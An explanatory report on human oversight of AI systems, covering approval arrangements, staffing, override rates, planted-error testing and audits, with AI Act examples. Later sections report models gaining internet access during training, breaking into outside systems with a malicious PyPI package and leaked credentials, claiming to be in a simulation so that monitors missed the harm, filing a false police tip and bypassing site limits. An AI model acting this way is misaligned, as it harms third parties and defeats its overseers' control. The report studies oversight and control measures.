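A checker can verify competence and training fairly easily from licences, course records and test results. AESIA recommends testing what staff learned from their training, especially when a new version of the system arrives. Authority is harder to verify, because productivity targets can stop staff from using the authority their job description gives them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that targets which reward quick acceptance of AI outputs undermine oversight. A checker could ask staff what happened the last time someone overruled the tool. If nobody can remember an occasion, either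 the tool is excellent or staff cannot overrule it in practice.

### Approve, monitor or review

People can exercise control at different times. With prior approval, the system takes each action only after a person agrees to it. With live monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With periodic review, someone examines the results of many past cases together, perhaps once a month, and changes the system or the way people use it.

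The label "human on the loop" has more than one meaning. Writers on AI, including those who discuss autonomous weapons, often use it for live monitoring and use "human in the loop" for approval. AESIA uses "human on the loop" for a person who checks an action afterwards and can reverse it. A hospital that puts the term in a contract should therefore define it.

Approval suits decisions that can wait and are hard to undo. AESIA usually recommends it for high-risk systems, even at high volumes, because correcting a decision afterwards may be too late to protect someone's rights. This makes sense for AESIA's example of a system that proposes family aid amounts, since a family can normally wait a day for an official to check the figure.

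AESIA applies the same rule to its insulin pump, but the rule works only for a device that proposes a few doses a day. Many real systems adjust insulin delivery every five minutes or so, which is about 288 times a day. A doctor who spent three minutes on each adjustment would need about 14.4 hours a day for one patient.

Live monitoring works if a person can act before the harm occurs, which gives a simple condition:

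time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

If the head-CT tool starts putting scans in random order, and the radiologist needs ten minutes to notice, five to decide and one to switch the tool off, the fault lasts 16 minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a patient with a bleed can safely wait. Where harm follows within seconds, monitoring by a person can't satisfy the condition, and the system needs an automatic limit or approval before it acts.

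Periodic review finds problems that nobody can see in a single case. Suppose a hospital group treats 600 patients with bleeds in a year, 150 of them over 80, and the tool misses 18 bleeds in the older patients and 18 in the younger ones. A radiologist who reviews the misses one at a time sees equal numbers from both groups and suspects nothing. Only someone who counts the whole year's cases will notice that the tool missed bleeds in 12% of the older patients (18 of 150) but 4% of the younger ones (18 of 450), a threefold difference.

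### Who oversees what

High-stakes systems usually need more than one of these arrangements, so someone has to track who does what. Gaube and colleagues developed a framework for this after a research seminar in 2025. They separate the task layer, where the work gets done, from the oversight layer, where people watch the work and intervene. In one of their examples, radiologists use a tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The task layer contains the diagnosis, the tool, the radiologists and the hospital's procedures. The oversight layer has its own goals, staff, software and procedures, including a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the hours set aside for those audits.

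One person can have a role in both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is doing the task, and when she corrects the tool's mistake she is also overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects a report.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as a slow decline in accuracy, and can lead to retraining or redesign.
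- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the provider retrain the model.

The division matters because the people who notice a problem often can't fix it. A radiologist can override the tool when it misses a bleed, but must rely on the developer, who never meets the patient, to retrain the model. The framework therefore includes a way for the groups to pass warnings to each other. A checker can test it by filing a trial report about a missed bleed and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can change the tool.

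Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for example by reading scans in order of arrival after a server crash. Error detection requires them to recognise a wrong output while the system appears to be working normally. Synergy requires them to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that people and the system together do better than either would alone.

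Catching errors isn't enough for synergy if overseers also override too many correct answers. Suppose the tool classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, and overseers catch 60 of its 100 errors but override 90 of its correct answers. The combined result is 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 correct scans, 30 fewer than with the tool alone. These overseers would still do well under a requirement that counts only the errors people catch.

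To oversee a system, people need information that they can get, notice and interpret. They must also be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for finding such gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether it made oversight more effective.

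### What a good approval record contains

When a framework relies on approval, the auditor needs evidence that a person made a real decision. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a design in which software blocks high-risk actions until someone approves them. In one example, a clinical system recommends changes to high-risk drugs. No order reaches the pharmacy until a licensed clinician has reviewed the data and the system's reasoning and approved the change in writing. For drugs with a narrow gap between a useful and a harmful dose, a second clinician must review the change independently. The software logs each action with the time and the person's identity.

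An approval record for a blood-thinning drug could look like this:

| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Doctor D-12, logged in with a personal card |
| With what authority | Licensed prescriber for ward 6, confirmed at login |
| Shown what | Proposal to raise warfarin from 4 mg to 5 mg; this morning's blood results; the system's reasons; two alternatives |
| Decided what | Changed the dose to 4.5 mg because the patient started an antibiotic yesterday |
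| When | Opened at 09:12:05, decided at 09:14:40 |
| Second approval | Doctor D-31 opened the case separately and agreed at 09:21:16 |

Designers most easily forget to record what the person saw. If the screen left out the antibiotic, the doctor approved a different decision from the one the investigator later reads about. The record also lists the system's proposal next to the final dose, as AESIA recommends, so a reviewer can calculate how often doctors change the proposals. The two times show that the doctor spent 155 seconds on the case. That doesn't prove she thought about it, but an approval after two seconds would be good evidence that she didn't.

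An approval should cover one exact action. When the doctor approves a proposal, the software can store a hash of it and refuse to send any order with a different hash. This prevents an agent from getting approval for 4.5 mg and then ordering 45 mg. The approval should also expire when the facts change, for example if new blood results arrive before the pharmacy prepares the drug.

### The staffing sum

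Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no minimum time per case. The arithmetic is easy, though, and a checker should do it early. Suppose a public agency uses a system like AESIA's to propose family aid in 1,200 cases a day, and an official needs three minutes to check each one:

1,200 cases × 3 minutes = 3,600 minutes = 60 hours

60 hours ÷ 7.5 hours per reviewer = 8 reviewers

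Eight reviewers would be enough only if they worked without interruption, so the agency needs more than eight to cover holidays, sickness and difficult cases. If it employs only three, they have 67.5 seconds for each case. The agency could still truthfully write that an official approves every decision, and it could keep a complete record of every approval, but the staffing calculation would show that the officials have less than half the time they need.

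An agency that can't afford eight reviewers may prefer to check fewer cases but check them properly. Officials could spend ten minutes on each of the 120 most doubtful cases, which takes 20 hours, and three minutes on each of 50 cases chosen at random from the remaining 1,080, which takes another 2.5 hours. The total is 22.5 hours, or one 7.5-hour day for three people.

The drawback of this plan is that no person looks at most families' cases. If 2% of the 1,080 apparently safe proposals are wrong, that makes about 22 errors a day, and the random sample will contain about one of them. The agency can use the sample to estimate the error rate and notice when it rises, but sampling does almost nothing for the other 21 families. The plan is hard to reconcile with AESIA's advice that a person should validate each proposal, so the agency would have to show that its appeals process can find the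 errors and repair the harm they cause.

### When nobody answers

A framework has to specify what the system does when a reviewer is absent or too busy to respond. The worst rule is to treat silence as consent, because the system then acts without human control whenever reviewers are busiest. The clinical system designed by Kang and colleagues sends no orders without approval, so the patient stays on the old dose if a request goes unanswered.

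Blocking is usually the safer choice, but the delay can cause harm if the old dose is dangerous. A complete rule therefore needs a time limit, a second person who receives the request when time runs out, and a default action if that person doesn't respond either. For the blood-thinning drug, the system might alert the ward after ten minutes and the doctor on call after twenty. If neither responded, it would hold the next dose until someone had seen the patient. A clinician should choose the default for each drug in advance, since holding a dose can be dangerous too.

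The rule is easy to test. The checker submits a trial request, asks everyone to ignore it, and confirms that the action doesn't happen, that the second person receives the alert on time, and that the log contains "no answer" instead of an approval.

### How quickly people can stop a system

Stopping a system is the last of Article 14's five abilities, and the system has to halt in a safe state. A stop button alone may not be enough, because an insulin pump that simply stopped would leave the patient without insulin. AESIA therefore combines immediate deactivation with a plan that keeps the underlying service running.

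OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

The August document also included a rule for doubtful cases. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is sensible because the teams don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop the work. But an expectation to pause is weaker than an automatic stop, and the rule doesn't specify who decides if the teams disagree.

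A real stop took much longer. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours, at least two of them after the person had started checking. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches at the time.

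OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it doesn't yet trust their training to prevent harm. A model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work, and another before public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the software stops the job without waiting for a person.

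OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their program. The delay arises because the machines store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself fails. This default is right for research, where an interruption costs money, but would be a poor choice for an insulin pump.

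The 35 seconds cover only the halt itself, while most of the September delay came from deciding to halt. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 minutes to investigate it, so a response that used all the allowed time would take just over an hour, and the halt would be about 1% of that. Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and that many agents do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. Halting them also doesn't undo anything they have already sent or changed.

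Monitoring on this scale requires resources, as do the agency's eight reviewers. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. An auditor could verify the whole chain by planting a harmless violation without warning and recording the times of the violation, the alert, the decision and the last word of output.

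## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

An override helps only if someone notices that the system is wrong. If the head-CT tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, her authority to overrule the tool doesn't help the patient. Researchers have measured how often people notice AI errors, and most of the results are discouraging. The studies mostly used hiring choices, factual questions and computer commands, which are easier to stage than brain scans.

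Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies on governments' use of algorithms call for oversight that people can't provide. He thought these policies could do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame when it fails. He wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

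In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together lowered performance on decision tasks and raised it on content creation. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered its performance, but when the people were better, the combination beat both. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The pattern is still a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to buy a tool when it does the job better than their staff, which is the situation in which adding people usually lowered performance.

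### How wrong overrides cancel right ones

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, overseers spoiled a tenth of the correct answers and made the overall result worse. The benefit of review can vanish even when wrongful overrides are much rarer. Suppose a system produces 1,200 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors, but they also override 1% of the correct outputs:

wrong outputs: 1,200 × 2% = 24, of which reviewers correct 12

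correct outputs: 1,200 − 24 = 1,176, of which reviewers spoil 1%, or about 12

The reviewers have done a day's work and the number of wrong results is still 24. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > wrongful override rate × (1 − error rate)

The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on its outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than 1.02% of the correct outputs. If the provider improves the system until only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, that limit falls to 0.25%. In a set of 1,200 outputs, there would then be six errors and reviewers would catch three, so wrongly overriding three of the 1,194 correct outputs would cancel the benefit.

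This sum gives all errors equal weight, but they often aren't equally bad. If the 12 corrected errors were missed bleeds and the 12 new ones were healthy patients moved up the worklist, the review was well worth doing. But when a system decides who receives family aid, a wrongful override can hurt a family as much as a wrong proposal.

### Judges who know the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested what people do when they know that an AI system is usually but not always right. They gave 192 people recruited online four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

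Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would probably have done better by copying its answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and they ended up with the right answer on 72 of these (37.5%). But their overall score of 71% implies that they also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had got right.

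Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. This technique relies on the model's inconsistency, so it would probably fail on a model that is consistently wrong.

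More time didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

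Both models are now old, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. A radiologist who can read a scan unaided is much better placed to catch errors than a freelancer judging Lojban. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably succeeded in part because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage the researchers expect to shrink as models improve.

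### Professionals with a biased adviser

Job experience doesn't guarantee good oversight either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more for picking someone who had done well.

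About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic system they discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The warning did not prevent this, so a similar warning on a login screen would probably achieve little.

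The professionals chose the applicant a system clearly favored only about 55% of the time, although following either system would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. People overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic system still shifted their choices on average. An auditor who saw how often they disagreed with the generic system might have concluded that oversight was working well.

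Participants were paid only about €4 to €6 each, and no real job or loan depended on their choices. But interviews with 13 of them suggest that oversight in real workplaces may not be much better. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

University of Washington researchers ran a similar test with race, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations.

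### What an override rate can't show

Many organisations track how often staff override a system because the logs make overrides easy to count, but the number means little by itself. Here are three invented teams that each review the same 1,200 outputs, of which 24 are wrong, and each override 24 outputs.

| Team | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong results after review |
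|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 2% | 24 |
| C | 0 | 24 | 2% | 48 |

Team A corrects every error and Team C doubles the number of errors, but their override rates are identical. A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may rarely be wrong or the staff may have stopped checking. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong.

Planted errors provide this knowledge. The method is simple:

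1. An expert prepares outputs that are wrong in the ways the system is known to fail, together with correct ones.
2. The tester mixes them into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are.
3. Software intercepts each planted output after the reviewer's decision, so that it has no effect.
4. The tester calculates the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the share of planted correct outputs that they overrode.

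The results also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, and in the same period they catch 12 real ones. If they catch about half of all errors, there were probably about 24 real ones, of which they missed 12. The estimate is rough, because catching 15 out of 30 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 33% to 67%, which would put the number of real errors between 18 and 36. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. If a tester plants only large, obvious bleeds, the radiologists' measured catch rate will be too high and the estimate of missed errors too low.

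Unlike AESIA's forced-error mode, this method uses the live queue, so a fake scan takes up a radiologist's time while a real patient waits. The hospital could reduce the problem by running the test on a quiet shift and telling staff only that it will happen sometime that month.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. This is sensible because the tests would measure how many errors oversight catches, rather than whether it exists.

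### Developers who approve almost everything

The largest planted-error test among these studies of oversight concerns coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

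This figure alone has the same weakness as any override rate, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester clicked "approve".

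Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this habit of approving requests without paying attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that people had approved, while people caught six that it had let through. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription types.

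Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, so a developer with a real database to lose might be more careful. And the comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have blocked. Still, it's hard to see how these limitations could explain most of the gap of 75 percentage points.

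Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

Many developers deal with the constant permission requests by switching them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An organisation could truthfully write in its audit documents that the agent asks before acting, even though many of its developers have turned off the requests.

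In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is a predictable result of how companies design agents. The user has to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it times its questions around its own work. Developers start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

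Mitchell and colleagues also expect the damage to build up. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. They add that companies train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape later models.

Their position paper contains no experiment. The fall from 17% to 5% within one session of Anthropic's test supports their point about fatigue. There is less evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill, because much of the research they cite concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

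### When nobody is asked to approve

Agents can also work for hours without consulting anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one intervened as the model used its tools.

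In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar severity. One person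 spending a minute on each of those 9.2 million would need more than 90 working years, so it was not practical for people to review everything.

AI reviewers can make much the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the claim in that reasoning that the model's surroundings were simulated and so identified no real harm. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

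In a much smaller incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

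Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with others in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. That seems fair for the harm done, but the police case still shows that oversight after the event can be too slow, since a model can submit a form in a moment and nobody can reliably withdraw it once someone has read it.

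Anthropic responded by changing its safeguards to act before a model's action takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that model's task was to use real webpages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations altogether.

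### What helps people catch more

People do sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine article mentions child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time. Vaccaro's results suggest that overseers do best when they are better at the task than the system or have information it lacks. For example, a radiologist who has the patient's history, which the head-CT tool isn't given, has a real chance of improving on the tool's output.

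Showing overseers arguments for both possible answers can also help them catch errors. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read such arguments before they questioned the model. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, and they moved less readily towards its answer. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but this difference was not reliable. The researchers found the benefit in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before it is written into a standard.

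Explanations have been less effective. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade, but the biased system still influenced them. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

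Some evidence supports preparing people before they start. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. The measure is simple and its effect modest, and because the result concerns bias, it may not help with missed bleeds.

Workload probably matters more. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or the kinds of mistakes they had learned to expect from the system. They also wanted a clear description of their role and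 a chance to compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops explored what reviewers need and don't show whether these changes would help them catch more errors.

Anthropic's figures support asking people fewer, broader questions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections may be about taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. Shorter sessions should also help, since testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early on as after 50 requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points.

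None of these measures comes close to what automatic screening achieved in Anthropic's test. If people and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, only six more than auto mode alone. Anthropic still advises developers to review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits the data if the software handles routine commands and a person sees only a few important ones a day. A hospital or agency that adopts this arrangement should plant errors among those few as well, because the 13.6% figure comes from people who were answering requests all session and may not apply to people who review only a few.

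## How is an audit of an AI system carried out?

The imaginary hospital tested its own override and recorded 60 successes in 60 trial changes to the worklist. An outside auditor must check whether this record is true and whether the trials covered everyone who might need the override. AI auditors have no settled procedure for this. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapted a procedure from financial auditing and called it the criterion audit.

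In a criterion audit, an independent auditor compares a system with a public list of conditions derived from a law or standard. Each condition has to be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can actually get. The work has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns what the system does and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Documents.** The organisation submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where the evidence is thin and forms a provisional opinion.
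3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading original messages or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The organisation may first point out factual errors.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that shows whether it passed.

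Auditors can run tests themselves or check tests that the organisation has run. Lam and colleagues based their procedure on the second approach because it is cheaper when a company has hundreds of algorithms and its own audit team, and because auditors don't have to judge the quality of their own testing. They acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An override takes seconds to try, so auditors have little reason not to test it themselves.

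The procedure also ends with the certificate, so it has no step for checking whether the organisation fixed the problems the auditor found. In the prototype by Kim and colleagues, the assessor checks at each new visit whether the organisation carried out the earlier recommendations and, if it didn't, asks what prevented it.

### From the AI Act to 66 checks

An auditor needs criteria before starting, and the AI Act's wording is too general to provide them. The verification framework by Buscemi and colleagues breaks the Act's eleven high-level requirements into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 checks. The researchers took most of the checks from technical standards, a professional manual for IT auditors and data protection law, and used scientific papers where those sources gave too little detail.

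For the head-CT tool's override, the chain begins with Article 14 and the requirement for human agency and oversight. Part of that requirement is "human in the loop", which includes a check called "manual override". In this check, the assessor confirms that an operator can take control at any time during operation, but the framework doesn't specify how many attempts to make or how many must succeed. The framework classes 53 of its 66 checks, including this one, as checks of process and only 13 as tests of behaviour.

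Buscemi and colleagues tried the framework on an AI system at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. According to their entry for manual override, engineers and operators can override the system's decisions during development. But the check is about operation, so an auditor would still need evidence from vehicles in use. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with simulated attacks, while others describe plans, such as a display that will tell people when the system is active. The case shows how to organise evidence under each legal requirement, but an auditor would have to add pass marks and verdicts.

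### Auditing the override on the head-CT tool

Suppose the hospital hires an auditor to check one requirement, that a clinician can override every flag. The details that follow are invented.

The auditor first sets the scope, which includes version 4.2 of the tool, the worklist software, every reading room and every shift, but not the accuracy of the flags. The auditor and the hospital then agree on a more precise criterion. Any clinician on the rota for head scans must be able to move any scan up or down the worklist, whether or not the tool flagged it. The change must take effect within five seconds and remain in place when the next scan arrives, because some software re-sorts the list and silently undoes manual changes.

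The auditor then asks for the provider's instructions, the hospital's override procedure, the list of account permissions, the duty rotas, six months of worklist logs and the record of the hospital's own test. The procedure allows any radiologist to override any flag. The test record is genuine, but the log shows that two permanent radiologists made all 60 changes in the test. The log also contains 412 real overrides. Locums, the temporary doctors who cover a third of the night shifts, sometimes moved scans up but never moved a flagged scan down.

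That could mean locums agree with every flag, so the auditor separately interviews a permanent radiologist, a trainee, a locum, the department manager and the administrator who creates the accounts. The auditor asks each clinician what happened the last time they disagreed with the tool. The locum says that when a flag is obviously wrong she leaves the scan where it is because the software rejects her change, but the manager has never heard of the problem.

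The auditor then tests the override with dummy scans, so that no patient has to wait. The tests cover all 12 combinations of account type (permanent, trainee or locum), scan (flagged or unflagged) and direction of move (up or down). The auditor tries each combination five times, on different workstations and shifts. Of the 60 changes, 55 take effect. The five failures are the five attempts to move a flagged scan down from a locum account.

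The report could word the finding like this:

| Part of the finding | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Any clinician on the rota for head scans can move any scan up or down the worklist, whatever its flag |
| Result | Not met |
| Evidence | All 5 attempts to move a flagged scan down from a locum account failed; the other 55 trial changes took effect. The log shows no such move by a locum in six months. A locum described the same fault |
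| Cause | The template for locum accounts lacks a permission |
| Consequence | When a locum works alone, a false alarm stays at the top of the list and other patients wait longer |
| Action | The hospital corrects the template and all existing locum accounts by 1 March; the auditor then repeats the 60 trials |

"Override arrangements need strengthening" would be a much worse finding, because nobody could tell what to fix or when they had fixed it. Reporting a success rate of 92% would also mislead readers, because the override works for permanent staff and trainees, but one kind of change never works for locums.

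The action covers existing accounts because correcting a template often changes only the accounts created from it later. The auditor repeats all 60 trials, including the 55 that succeeded, because the repair could break something else.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose all 60 changes succeed after the repair. The override could still fail occasionally. If it fails at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

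(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 4.9%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the auditor needs

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 tests without a failure.

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. A single failure makes a large difference:

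| Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The auditor should choose the number of tests in advance. An auditor who keeps adding tests after each failure until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad systems.

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations in which clinicians use the override. Sixty clicks on the same scan at the same workstation are closer to one trial than to 60 independent ones, because software tends to do the same thing under the same conditions. The auditor's 12 combinations help find a fault that affects one group, but they don't occur equally often on the ward. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the auditor should pick shifts, workstations and accounts at random from the rota. An auditor who wants a bound of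 4.9% for each of the three account types needs 60 successes from each, or 180 in total.

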